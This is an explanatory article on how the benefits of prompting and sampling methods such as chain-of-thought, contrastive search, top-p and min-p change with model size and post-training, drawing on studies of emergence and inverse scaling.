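# Do prompting and sampling methods still work as intended in very large language models?

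## What prompting and sampling methods are, and why model size might change them

Large language models are computer programs that continue text. People use them to answer questions, write code, translate and hold conversations, and researchers have devised many techniques for getting better results from an existing model. Prompting methods change the text given to the model, and sampling methods change how its output words are chosen. Neither alters the model, so both are easy to try and to copy from one model to the next. However, much of the standard advice comes from experiments on models far smaller than today's, and it does not always work the same way on larger ones.

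### How a prompt becomes text

The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a very large mathematical formula that takes this sequence of tokens and returns a probability for every token that could come next. In an example with made-up figures from Roots of Progress' essay *Can submarines swim?* (2023), the word after "living" might be "room" with a probability of 23%, "life" with 9% and "abroad" with 3%. To generate text, the program picks one token, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model on the longer sequence, repeating this until the answer is complete.

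The prompt is all the text the model receives before it produces anything. If *x* stands for the prompt and *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on for the tokens of the answer, then at step *i* the model supplies

P(*yᵢ* | *x*, *y*₁, …, *yᵢ*₋₁; *θ*)

where *θ* stands for the parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the formula. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion of them. A prompting method changes *x*, and so changes the probabilities. A sampling method (many researchers say "decoding method") leaves the probabilities alone and changes the rule that picks *yᵢ* from them. In both cases *θ* stays as training left it.

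For an arithmetic word problem, a zero-shot prompt contains only the question. A few-shot prompt adds a few solved problems before it, and a chain-of-thought prompt is meant to make the model write out intermediate steps before the answer. With any of these prompts, a sampling rule picks each token of the output. The simplest rule, greedy search, always picks the most probable token. Other rules draw at random, often after discarding the least probable candidates.

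How a model responds to a prompt depends heavily on its training. In pre-training, developers adjust the model's parameters so that it gets better at predicting missing or future words in a huge body of text (Xiao and Zhu, 2026, *Foundations of Large Language Models*). Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the right answers. A model with only this training is called a base model. It continues the text it is given, so it may well follow a question with another question. In post-training, developers train the base model further on instructions paired with good responses and on human judgements of its output. The result is an instruction-tuned model, which answers requests. Reasoning models have had additional training to write out their working at length before answering, whether or not the user asks for it. Post-training can therefore make a model do by default what a prompting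 method was meant to make it do.

### Early signs of a problem

The largest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, had 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-3 was 116 times larger. To make GPT-2 do a particular task reliably, users generally had to fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of that task. With a prompt alone, a poem could turn into a news article after a few lines. With GPT-3, users could describe the task in ordinary words or show a few examples, and the model would often do it without fine-tuning.

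In June 2020, one early user tried prompts by hand and got the impression that some techniques worked less well on larger models. Filling the prompt with loose keywords had helped to steer GPT-2, but with GPT-3 it seemed to do less or to make the output worse. Generating several completions and keeping the one with the highest overall probability seemed to raise quality on the smaller GPT-3 models, but on the largest it made poems more likely to get stuck repeating themselves or to reproduce famous verses from the training data. These impressions are not measurements, but they raised the possibility that a technique learned on one model is wrong for a model a hundred times its size.

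Three years later the same doubt came up about a sampling method, contrastive search. *A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation* (2022) had introduced it to deal with a familiar defect: greedy search tends to repeat itself, sometimes whole sentences at a time. Contrastive search takes the few most probable candidates for the next token (typically between three and ten) and picks the candidate *v* with the highest value of

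(1 − *α*) × P(*v*) − *α* × (greatest similarity between *v* and any earlier token)

The method measures similarity by comparing the representations, or lists of numbers, that the model computes for each token. A candidate that closely resembles a token already in the text gets a lower score, and *α*, a number between 0 and 1, sets the size of the penalty. At *α* = 0 the method is the same as greedy search.

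Su and Collier (2022), in *Contrastive Search Is What You Need For Neural Text Generation*, had human graders compare one GPT-2 model's continuations of web pages. The graders preferred contrastive search to nucleus sampling, a widely used random method, in 64% of comparisons, and preferred nucleus sampling in 20%. In a 2023 discussion under *Can submarines swim?*, one reader recommended contrastive search as the most interesting method of its kind, but warned that its inventors had benchmarked it only on very small models and that, as far as the reader knew, nobody had tried it at the scale of GPT-3. jade, a researcher in machine learning and security, agreed that it would be interesting to see it "applied to a larger model". The warning was accurate, as Su and Collier had generated their English continuations with a GPT-2 of 774 million parameters, and none of the English models on which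 they compared sampling methods had more than 2.7 billion. GPT-3 is about 65 times that size.

### Gain, and how it can change with size

A method's gain measures how much it helps a given model. The gain is the model's score with the method minus its score without it, on the same questions. As models grow, the gain can stay steady, appear, fade or reverse. The scores below, in percent, are invented to show each pattern.

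| Pattern | Small model: without → with (gain) | Medium model: without → with (gain) | Large model: without → with (gain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds | 20 → 30 (+10) | 45 → 55 (+10) | 70 → 80 (+10) |
| Appears | 20 → 20 (0) | 45 → 46 (+1) | 70 → 82 (+12) |
| Fades | 20 → 35 (+15) | 45 → 52 (+7) | 70 → 71 (+1) |
| Reverses | 20 → 30 (+10) | 45 → 47 (+2) | 70 → 64 (−6) |

On the small model, the method whose gain holds and the method whose gain reverses both add ten points. A researcher who could run only the small model would recommend them equally and would discard the method in the second row, which is the best of the four on the large model. Researchers call an effect emergent when it is absent in small models and present in large ones in a way that results from the small ones did not predict. The score *with* the method also rises from left to right in every row, including the last. Someone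 who applied the fourth method to each new model and never tested the models without it would see scores rise from 30 to 47 to 64 and would not notice that it lowers the large model's score.

A method's gain can shrink without anything having gone wrong. If a model already scores 97%, any method can add at most three percentage points. Or the larger model may do by default what the method was meant to elicit, which makes the method redundant, though it still uses tokens and time.

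Real patterns vary with the task, so they are less tidy than the table. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) measured how much two Llama 3 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, gained from reworded prompts on 120 tasks in 24 groups. The smaller model gained more in most groups, but the larger gained more in five, including program execution and information extraction. According to *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), larger models score worse than smaller ones on 7.7% of benchmark problems because standard prompts hide what the larger models can do. Telling the models to be brief put the larger ones ahead.

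A method's gain is the score with it minus the score without it, and the second score can be hard to measure because a model may use the method unprompted. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, measured the gain from chain-of-thought prompting on competition mathematics against two baselines. For the first, they asked the model for only its final answer but did not restrict what it wrote. For the second, they wrote the opening of the answer into the model's reply and cut it off a few words later, which left no room for working. Qwen4-Max, a commercial model run with its reasoning mode off, gained 2.7 points over the first baseline and 16.0 over the second. In the first, the model wrote long answers to 79% of the questions despite the instruction, so that baseline already included much of the benefit of chain-of-thought.

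The choice of comparison also affects conclusions about model size. Ariel and colleagues tested whether larger models gained more from chain-of-thought in eight series of models, each from one developer in several sizes. On competition mathematics, larger models gained more in seven of the eight series by the first measure, but in only four by the second. A claim that a gain fades or grows with size is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the method was compared with.

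### Two meanings of "works as intended"

A method can be said to work if it raises the score or, more strictly, only if it raises the score for the reason its designers gave. Methods that meet only the first standard are more common than one might expect. For example, asking for step-by-step working might raise a score because the steps lead to better answers, or merely because longer replies more often end in the format that the grading program accepts. The difference may not matter to a user with one model and one task, but it matters a good deal to anyone who wants to predict how the method will perform on the next model, since the designers' reason is usually the only ground for expecting the gain to carry over.

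Contrastive search, for example, uses a penalty that works only if the model's representations of different tokens are reasonably distinct. The designers believed, from work on GPT-2, that language models crowd these representations into a narrow region, so they prescribed an extra round of training to spread them out. Su and Collier checked 38 models, from 117 million to 30 billion parameters, and found the crowding only in the small and medium English versions of GPT-2. In those two, every candidate token received nearly the same penalty, so the method chose by probability alone, like greedy search. In the larger GPT-2 models, the penalty worked as designed without extra training. The designers had generalised from a peculiarity of the models they studied, and the method was more useful on other models than their theory implied.

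Small size alone is not enough to produce the crowding. GPT-Neo, an open model from a different developer, has a version with 125 million parameters, almost exactly the size of the smallest GPT-2, and it does not have the defect. Su and Collier left the cause open and listed training data and initial settings among the possibilities.

### Size and training change together

The GPT-Neo case suggests that almost every comparison between an old model and a new one mixes the effect of size with the effects of other changes. "Scale" can mean parameter count or training computation, and developers usually raise both at once. They also change the training text and the post-training. Even GPT-3 differed from GPT-2 in more than size, since it learned from a much larger and broader collection of text.

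Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026), in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, show how hard it is to separate the effects of model size from those of other changes. They ran five kinds of prompt on 218 Python programming tasks, using an older and a newer model from each of three developers. From GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, the gains from elaborate prompts shrank or turned negative. Qwen2.5, the successor to Qwen2, still gained substantially from examples and from prompts that show right and wrong reasoning side by side. The two Mistral models gave mixed results. Size can't explain the differences between the Qwen models, because both have 7 billion parameters. The newer Mistral model has 123 billion parameters, up from 7 billion, but its training also changed. OpenAI has not published the sizes of its two models. The study is good evidence that prompting advice goes out of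 date, but its evidence about the cause is weak.

A better comparison uses models of several sizes from one family, each with and without post-training. *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) did this for 14 sampling methods, including contrastive search, on Meta's Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. In one test, the models continued news articles and were scored out of 100 on how closely their output resembled human writing. On the base models, contrastive search beat greedy search by 56.6 points at 7 billion parameters, 36.2 at 13 billion and 52.8 at 70 billion. The gain varied, but a tenfold increase in size did not remove it. On the chat versions, which are the same sizes but have additional post-training, the gains were 12.1, 10.5 and 8.3 points.

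These results partly resolve the doubt raised in 2023. Contrastive search still helped on a model about 26 times larger than the largest English model on which its inventors had compared it with other methods, but post-training removed most of the benefit at every size. Shi and colleagues suggest that this is because the chat models repeat themselves much less, even under greedy search, which leaves less repetition for contrastive search to correct. Comparing only the 7-billion base model with the 70-billion chat model would show the gain falling from 56.6 points to 8.3, a drop that could easily be mistaken for an effect of size.

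Model size did have its own effect. On grade-school mathematics, Shi and colleagues measured how widely the 14 methods' scores spread around their average. In the base models, the spread fell from 23% of the average at 7 billion parameters to 12% at 70 billion, so the choice of method mattered less in the larger model. Post-training the 7-billion-parameter model reduced its spread from 23% to 6%. These figures do not isolate the effect of parameter count, because training a larger model on the same text also takes more computation.

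A gain that disappears on a larger model may also have been unreliable on the smaller one. *Prompt Engineering Techniques for Language Model Reasoning Lack Replicability* describes attempts to reproduce the reported benefits of zero-shot techniques, including chain-of-thought, on seven models or model families, from the open model BLOOM to GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. The results cast doubt on whether the benefits replicate or generalise. If a technique fails on a new model, it is worth rerunning it on the old one before attributing the difference to scale.

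## Methods that begin to work only above a certain size

Some methods don't help, or make performance worse, until the model is large enough. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) surveyed the cases known at the time and extended the term "emergent" from abilities to these methods.

Results from small models don't reveal such changes in advance, even though the overall performance of language models is quite predictable. Developers measure overall performance by the loss, which is high when a model gives low probabilities to the tokens that come next. The loss falls along a smooth curve as parameters, data and computation increase, but performance on a single task can still change abruptly, as Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*. Every GPT-3 model with fewer than 6 billion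 parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time, while the 13-billion model managed 8% and the 175-billion model 80%. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to the weather, where a seasonal average is easier to forecast than a particular day. Any one task is a tiny part of what a model learns to predict, so performance on it can change quickly while the average hardly moves.

### The thresholds reported in 2022

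For each technique, Wei and colleagues gave the scale at which it began to help, measured in parameters and in the number of arithmetic operations used in training. These are eight of their entries.

| Method | What it involves | Parameters | Training operations | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scratchpad, on 8-digit addition | Training the model to write intermediate results | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ | LaMDA (Google) |
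| Self-assessed calibration | Asking the model how likely its own answer is to be true | 52 billion | 2.6 × 10²³ | Anthropic research model |
| Chain-of-thought, on maths word problems | Showing examples with worked steps | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ | LaMDA |
| Self-consistency | Taking the most common of several sampled answers | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ | LaMDA |
| Instruction tuning | Training the model on tasks phrased as instructions | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ | FLAN, a version of LaMDA |
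| Zero-shot chain-of-thought | Asking for steps without showing examples | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | GPT-3 |
| Least-to-most prompting | Splitting a problem into easier ones and solving them in order | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | GPT-3 |
| Explanations in the prompt | Adding explanations to the examples | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ | Gopher (DeepMind) |

Scratchpads and instruction tuning are strictly training methods, because they change the model's parameters, but they show the same pattern. The highest threshold in the table is 7,000 times the lowest, so the methods do not all start to work at the same size. Wei and colleagues offered few explanations. One was that a problem with many sequential steps may need a model with a matching number of layers.

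The thresholds are also known only roughly. Instruction tuning lowered scores in models of 8 billion parameters or fewer and raised them at 68 billion, so the threshold could be anywhere between those sizes. The order of the thresholds depends on whether scale is measured in parameters or training computation. Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model is smaller than the 68-billion-parameter LaMDA but took twice as much computation to train.

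### How the thresholds moved

Wei and colleagues warned that better data, model designs or training could lower any of these sizes. They cited 14 test tasks on which Google's PaLM model with 62 billion parameters scored above chance, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion were close to guessing. They also noted that shortly after the 68-billion result for instruction tuning, another group got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture. OpenAI then added training on human feedback, and human raters preferred the output of its 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to that of much larger models.

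The trend continued with LLaMA, Meta's 2023 series, whose 13-billion-parameter version beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to more training text and better filtering. The 2022 size thresholds record what the models of that time needed, so a small model's failure then is little evidence of what a small model can do today.

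In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model gives less biased answers when the prompt asks it to. They used eight model sizes from 810 million to 175 billion parameters, all post-trained on the same human feedback. In one test, the models filled in a pronoun in sentences about nurses, electricians and other workers. Without the request, the models' preference for female pronouns had a correlation of about 0.6 with the real share of women in each occupation, at every size. The request lowered the correlation only in models with at least 22 billion parameters. When the 175-billion-parameter model also reasoned about how to avoid bias before answering, the correlation fell to about zero.

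A second test used questions that invite a stereotyped answer the text does not support. The request cut the largest model's bias score by about 43%, or by 84% when combined with reasoning. This is weaker evidence for a threshold, because models below 22 billion parameters already had bias scores near zero, so the request had nothing to correct. In a third test, on law school admissions, the largest model overcorrected. It was 3% less likely to admit a Black student than an otherwise identical white student when it did not receive the request, and 7% more likely when it received the request and used reasoning.

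*Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2024) reports the effect in a much smaller model, Microsoft's Phi-3, with 3.8 billion parameters. On the stereotype questions, Phi-3 beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, whether or not the models were asked to avoid bias. Liu and colleagues credited its safety training. A 1-billion-parameter model got worse when asked to avoid bias, and two smaller ones could not keep to the answer format. The models came from four different families, so 3.8 billion, like 22 billion before it, is not a natural boundary.

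It is also unclear why the request works. Ganguli and colleagues thought that larger models were better at both following instructions and understanding concepts such as stereotyping. Liu and colleagues found some support for each explanation. Even a vague request helped models with 3.8 billion or more parameters, but when the prompt asked for a *biased* answer, the 7- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 models became more biased on every test. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024), however, concludes from other experiments that the models are not morally sensitive and make poor use of outside feedback. If that is right, the method raises the score mostly because the models follow instructions, and it should work in models of any size that do this well.

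### Jumps that come from the scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, objected that many of the reported jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Their argument starts from the smooth fall in loss. Suppose that the loss per token of a model with *N* parameters is

loss(*N*) = (*N*/*c*)^*α*, with *c* > 0 and *α* < 0

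The probability that the model gets a token right is then *p* = exp(−loss), which rises smoothly with size. But many tests give credit only if the whole answer matches. If the answer has *k* tokens, each independently right with probability *p*, the chance of a match is about *p*^*k*. The expected number of wrong tokens is *k*(1 − *p*), which falls linearly as *p* rises.

The objection applies to methods as well as abilities. For example, a hypothetical method might remove a fifth of the token errors from every model's ten-token answers.

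| *p*: without → with the method | Average wrong tokens | Exact matches | Gain in exact matches (points, rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 → 0.60 | 5 → 4 | 0.1% → 0.6% | +0.5 |
| 0.80 → 0.84 | 2 → 1.6 | 10.7% → 17.5% | +7 |
| 0.90 → 0.92 | 1 → 0.8 | 34.9% → 43.4% | +9 |
| 0.99 → 0.992 | 0.1 → 0.08 | 90.4% → 92.3% | +2 |

Without the method, the exact-match rate rises from about 0.1% to 90% as *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.99. The method helps all four models in the same proportion, but the weakest could easily get no correct answers on a 100-question test with or without it. Measured by exact matches, the method's benefit therefore seems to appear at a certain size and then shrink. The formula is only an approximation because the tokens of a real answer are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged.

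Multiple-choice tests can produce jumps in another way, because a model gets full credit once the right option becomes its most probable one and no credit before that. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case with an underlying score, *z* = *a* log *s* + *b*, that rises steadily with scale *s*. The test records only whether *z* has passed some threshold, so the recorded result stays flat and then jumps.

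To test the argument, Schaeffer and colleagues scored GPT-3 models' answers to two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems. The larger models seemed to acquire arithmetic suddenly when scored by exact match, but the same answers improved smoothly with model size when scored by how many tokens would have to change to correct them. With a larger set of test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance on exact match. Schaeffer and colleagues also examined the claimed cases of sudden improvement in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, and found that over 92% of them involved one of two metrics, exact match or multiple-choice grade.

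This undermines the idea that small models lack such abilities altogether. The jump still matters to users, who often need the whole answer to be right, such as every digit of a sum.

### Jumps that remain

In 2022, Wei and colleagues called the scoring explanation incomplete because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where the model picks from a few options and partial credit does not arise. These jumps do not rule out the explanation, because picking an option is also scored as all-or-nothing. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored several multiple-choice tasks using the probabilities that LaMDA models assigned to the options, the jumps disappeared.

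Du and colleagues supplied better evidence. They trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of text and plotted their scores against loss instead of size. Models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters fell on a single curve. On eight of twelve datasets, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, which were exams and maths problems in English and Chinese, the models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. The jump on the exams remained when Du and colleagues used a continuous measure, the probability of the correct choice. A second continuous measure began to improve before the threshold, though they argued that this need not mean better performance on the task.

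Their result also helps explain why the thresholds measured in parameters kept changing, since a smaller model can reach the same loss if it trains on more text. The loss value of 2.2 is specific to their setup, because loss depends on the training text and on how the developer splits it into tokens.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, also found jumps under a continuous measure on two benchmarks, and asked whether one could see them coming. They fine-tuned models that were still guessing and found that these began to beat chance at a higher loss, meaning at an earlier stage, than models with only a few examples in the prompt. More fine-tuning data moved the point further. If *D* is the number of fine-tuning examples, the loss at which the ability appears is roughly

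*E*(*D*) = *k* (log *D*)^*α* + *C*

where *k*, *α* and *C* are numbers fitted to the results. Setting *D* to the handful of examples in a prompt gives a forecast for prompting. In the best cases, it worked from models trained with a quarter of the computation at which the jump occurred. That is useful but short-sighted. The two LaMDA models on either side of the instruction-tuning threshold differed more than eighteenfold in training computation. The forecasts also concern scores on a task, and nobody can assume that they hold for the gain from a method.

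Whether a model of a given size gains an ability also depends partly on chance. Developers usually train one model of each size, but Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 200 small models at each size to add long numbers, changing only the random starting point. The runs split into two groups, those that learned to add longer numbers than they had seen in training and those that did not. As size increased, the share of successful runs grew gradually, while the most common result jumped. Some runs succeeded at sizes well below the one at which most did. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar split when they reset part of a 500-million-parameter Qwen2.5 model 80 times and retrained it each time on material that included exam questions. Some copies learned the multiple-choice format and others never did, whereas every copy of the 1.5-billion-parameter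 version learned it. The split also appeared under continuous measures.

Some of these changes have a visible cause inside the model. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) followed ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a sequence that had appeared earlier in the prompt. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, but all ten runs at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million did. The ability appeared abruptly when the model learned which earlier tokens to draw on, known as an attention pattern. When Baherwani and colleagues copied the patterns into a version of the model saved just before that point, most of the ability appeared immediately.

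Each side of the dispute therefore seems to be partly right. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, the choice of metric explains some of the reported jumps but not all. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) likewise note that careful metrics reduce the irregularity without removing it, and cite an earlier finding that as few as 39% of tasks improve reliably with scale.

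### Larger models that did worse

On some tasks the pattern reverses, and larger models score lower than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes 11 such tasks, the winners among 99 entries to a public contest called the Inverse Scaling Prize. Several tasks had prompts that conflicted with what the model had learned in training. In one, the model had to repeat a sentence exactly, including a spelling mistake. Small models usually copied the mistake, but larger ones more often corrected it. Other tasks contained an easier problem that a model could mistake for the real one. For example, when asked what a beagle is *not*, a model that overlooks the "not" will confidently choose "dog", while a weaker model guesses.

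One winning task in the Inverse Scaling Prize showed that examples in a prompt can make a model's answers worse. The model had to say whether a person had been right to take a bet, given the odds. The prompt gave ten examples with correct answers, but in every one, either a good bet won or a bad bet lost. The final question described a bad bet that won. Smaller models answered at random. Starting at around 10²² training operations, larger models picked up the accidental pattern and did worse than chance. Someone who tested these examples only on a small model would have seen no benefit and missed the harm to larger models.

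On some tasks, scores that had fallen with model size rose again in still larger models. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran the 11 tasks on PaLM models with up to 540 billion parameters and about five times the training computation of any model in the contest. Scores fell and then rose on six tasks, rose throughout on one, and kept falling on four. The researchers guessed that medium-sized models are capable enough to be distracted by the easier problem, while large ones are capable enough to ignore it. McKenzie and colleagues point out that on three of the six tasks the larger PaLM models still scored below the small ones. On a task about ignoring instructions planted in a text, the pattern was reversed, and performance first improved with size and then got worse.

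With one worked example in the prompt, performance no longer declined steadily with model size on any of the four remaining tasks. Adding chain-of-thought reasoning to the example helped PaLM models of 8 billion parameters and up on almost all tasks, but on one task, which redefined familiar symbols, only the 540-billion model gained, by about six points. In the 2022 survey, chain-of-thought began to help PaLM on another set of questions at 62 billion parameters. So even within one model family, the size at which the method starts to help depends heavily on the task.

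### When a method has failed on a small model

When a method fails on a small model, the model may lack something the method requires. But the score may also have been too coarse to register a small improvement, the training run may have turned out badly, or the model's training may have caused the failure rather than its size. Researchers can check some of these explanations with little effort by using more questions, or by measuring the probability of the correct answer as well as counting exact matches. Repeating the test on a second model of similar size but different training helps separate the effect of size from the other causes.

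A method that involves training, such as a scratchpad, may also fail on a small model because the researcher tried too few training settings. Lourie and colleagues trained many small models with randomly chosen settings. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of these settings came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. The experiment did not test prompts.

Explanations for a failure deserve particular caution, because a wrong one can lead researchers to give up on an approach that only needs more scale. With one example in the prompt, GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected the model's design or training objective, and suggested building a different kind of model of similar size. PaLM, which has the same basic design but 540 billion parameters, later did the task.

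Failure on a small model does not suggest that a method will work on a larger one. The 2022 table includes only methods that eventually worked, and there is no matching list of methods that failed at every size, so nobody knows how often a method that fails on small models works on larger ones. Retesting on a larger model is inexpensive, at least for prompting methods.

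## Temperature, truncation and voting: choosing among a model's outputs

Around 2018 to 2020, researchers devised several of today's common sampling rules to compensate for a particular weakness in the probabilities produced by GPT-2 and models of similar size. How useful these rules are on a newer model depends on how much of that weakness remains.

### The formulas

A model's final layer gives every token *v* a score, *z*(*v*), also called a logit. The program turns these scores into probabilities, and a setting called temperature, *T*, controls how strongly the probabilities favour the high scores. Kong and Lin (2026), in *Read the Room Before Your Model Generates*, give the standard formula:

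P(*v*) = exp(*z*(*v*)/*T*) / Σ exp(*z*(*u*)/*T*), where the sum runs over every token *u*

At *T* = 1, the probabilities are the ones the model learned. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the top token, and near zero, sampling becomes greedy search. Higher temperatures make the probabilities more even.

Truncation methods remove the least probable tokens before the draw. They differ in where they cut:

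- Top-k sampling keeps the *k* most probable tokens.
- Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*.
- Min-p sampling keeps every token whose probability is at least *m* times that of the top token, where *m* is a number between 0 and 1.

The program then divides each surviving token's probability by the sum of the surviving probabilities, so that they add up to 1 again. *What Do You Get When You Cross Beam Search with Nucleus Sampling?* (2021) gives the formula for top-p. If *S* is the set of surviving tokens, the new probability of a token *v* in *S* is P(*v*) / Σ P(*u*), where the sum is over every token *u* in *S*. All other tokens get a probability of zero.

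The table applies each rule to four tokens with scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The truncation methods use a temperature of 1.

| Rule | Score 3 | Score 2 | Score 1 | Score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *T* = 1, no truncation | 64.4% | 23.7% | 8.7% | 3.2% |
| *T* = 0.5 | 86.5% | 11.7% | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| *T* = 2 | 45.5% | 27.6% | 16.7% | 10.2% |
| Top-k, *k* = 2 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p, *p* = 0.9 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 0 |
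| Min-p, *m* = 0.1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 0 |

Top-p keeps three tokens because the first two add up to only 88.1%. Min-p keeps the same three because the third token, at 8.7%, is above its cut-off of a tenth of 64.4%. The two rules often keep different sets of tokens. If the top five tokens have probabilities of 80%, 7%, 3%, 2% and 1%, top-p at 0.9 keeps three of them, while min-p at 0.1 has a cut-off of 8% and keeps only the first.

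*Beyond Tokens*, a survey of sampling methods by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), describes a more obvious weakness in top-k. A fixed *k* excludes good candidates when many words would fit, and lets in bad ones when only one would. Top-p and min-p instead adjust the number of candidates at each step.

If the program applies temperature before truncation, temperature also changes which tokens top-p and min-p remove. At *T* = 2, both methods keep all four tokens with the settings above. Min-p keeps a token if its score is within *T* × ln(1/*m*) of the top score, so with *m* = 0.1 the allowed gap is 2.3 at *T* = 1 and 4.6 at *T* = 2. Top-k keeps the same tokens at any temperature.

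### Dull loops and an unreliable tail

Ari Holtzman and colleagues proposed top-p in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) to address two faults in text from models such as GPT-2. Always choosing the most likely continuation produced bland text that got stuck in loops, both with greedy search and with beam search, which tracks several partial texts and returns the most probable one it finds. Sampling at random from the model's full probabilities produced incoherent text.

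Holtzman and colleagues blamed the incoherence on an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens that each have a very low probability. The model assigns them too much probability in total, so random sampling picks them too often. Most of the probability is usually concentrated in between one and a thousand tokens, and top-p samples only from those.

The tail matters because a text contains many draws. If each token has a 1% chance of being a bad draw, and the draws are independent, the chance of at least one bad draw in 200 tokens is

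1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

If each token has a 0.1% chance of being bad, a 200-token output has an 18% chance of containing at least one bad token. A single bad token can do lasting damage because the model continues as though it belonged there. A modest improvement in the model's probabilities could make truncation much less necessary, but longer outputs increase the risk. To keep the risk at 18% over 10,000 tokens, a plausible length for a reasoning model's working, the error rate would have to fall to 0.002% per token. This calculation is too pessimistic for a model that can notice and correct its mistakes.

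Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, gave a theoretical reason why truncation works. They proved that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every remaining token has a true probability above zero, and so could really occur in that position. One known source of error in the tail is that a model computes the probabilities of its whole vocabulary from a much shorter list of numbers, so it cannot represent every possible pattern of probabilities. Larger models generally use longer lists, which is a reason to expect their tails to be more accurate, but it doesn't show by how much.

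### Why truncation matters less when the model is confident

If the top token has a probability of 98%, truncation can change at most 2% of the draws at that position. The other tokens may also be harmless, for instance if they are mostly synonyms of the top one. Removing them then has almost no effect on quality, whichever formula the method uses.

Post-training makes models much more confident in this sense. Shi and colleagues compared 14 methods on Llama 2 and found that the choice of method mattered less in larger and post-trained models. They also measured entropy, which is high when probability is spread over many tokens and zero when one token has all of it. On maths problems, average entropy was 1.05 for the 7-billion-parameter base model and 0.27 for the chat version. On news articles, it was 2.37 and 0.52. If the entropies use natural logarithms, as is usual, the news figures correspond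 to a choice among about eleven equally likely tokens before post-training and fewer than two after.

The table uses their scores to show how this affects top-p. It gives top-p's score minus greedy search's, in points. The news column measures resemblance to human writing, and the other two count correct answers.

| Llama 2 model | News articles | Grade-school maths | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
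| 7 billion, base | +55.1 | −0.9 | −3.0 |
| 13 billion, base | +35.8 | −3.9 | −5.6 |
| 70 billion, base | +50.3 | −4.0 | −8.6 |
| 7 billion, chat | +18.4 | −0.5 | +0.4 |
| 13 billion, chat | +10.2 | +1.4 | +1.4 |
| 70 billion, chat | +4.5 | +1.1 | −0.6 |

In base models of every size, top-p fixes the dull repetition that Holtzman and colleagues described, so scale alone did not remove the problem. On maths and programming, top-p does worse than greedy search, and the gap in points is wider in larger models. Post-training removes most of top-p's benefit and nearly all of its harm. Among the chat models, the benefit on news articles also shrinks steadily as size increases.

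These results use the best setting of each method for each task. Few users tune so carefully. Shi and colleagues found that using one temperature for every task lowered the 7-billion-parameter base model's average performance by 11.6%, but the chat version's by only 3.9%.

Some methods improved greatly with model size. Eta sampling, which sets its cut-off according to the entropy, solved 9.4% of the programming problems at 7 billion parameters, less than half the best method's score. At 70 billion it solved 38.8%, against a best of 43.4%. However, the method is sensitive to numerical precision. When Shi and colleagues stored the 13-billion model's parameters at 8-bit precision, eta sampling's score fell from 21.6% to 11.8%, yet at 4-bit precision it was 21.0%. Part of the apparent effect of size may therefore come from rounding.

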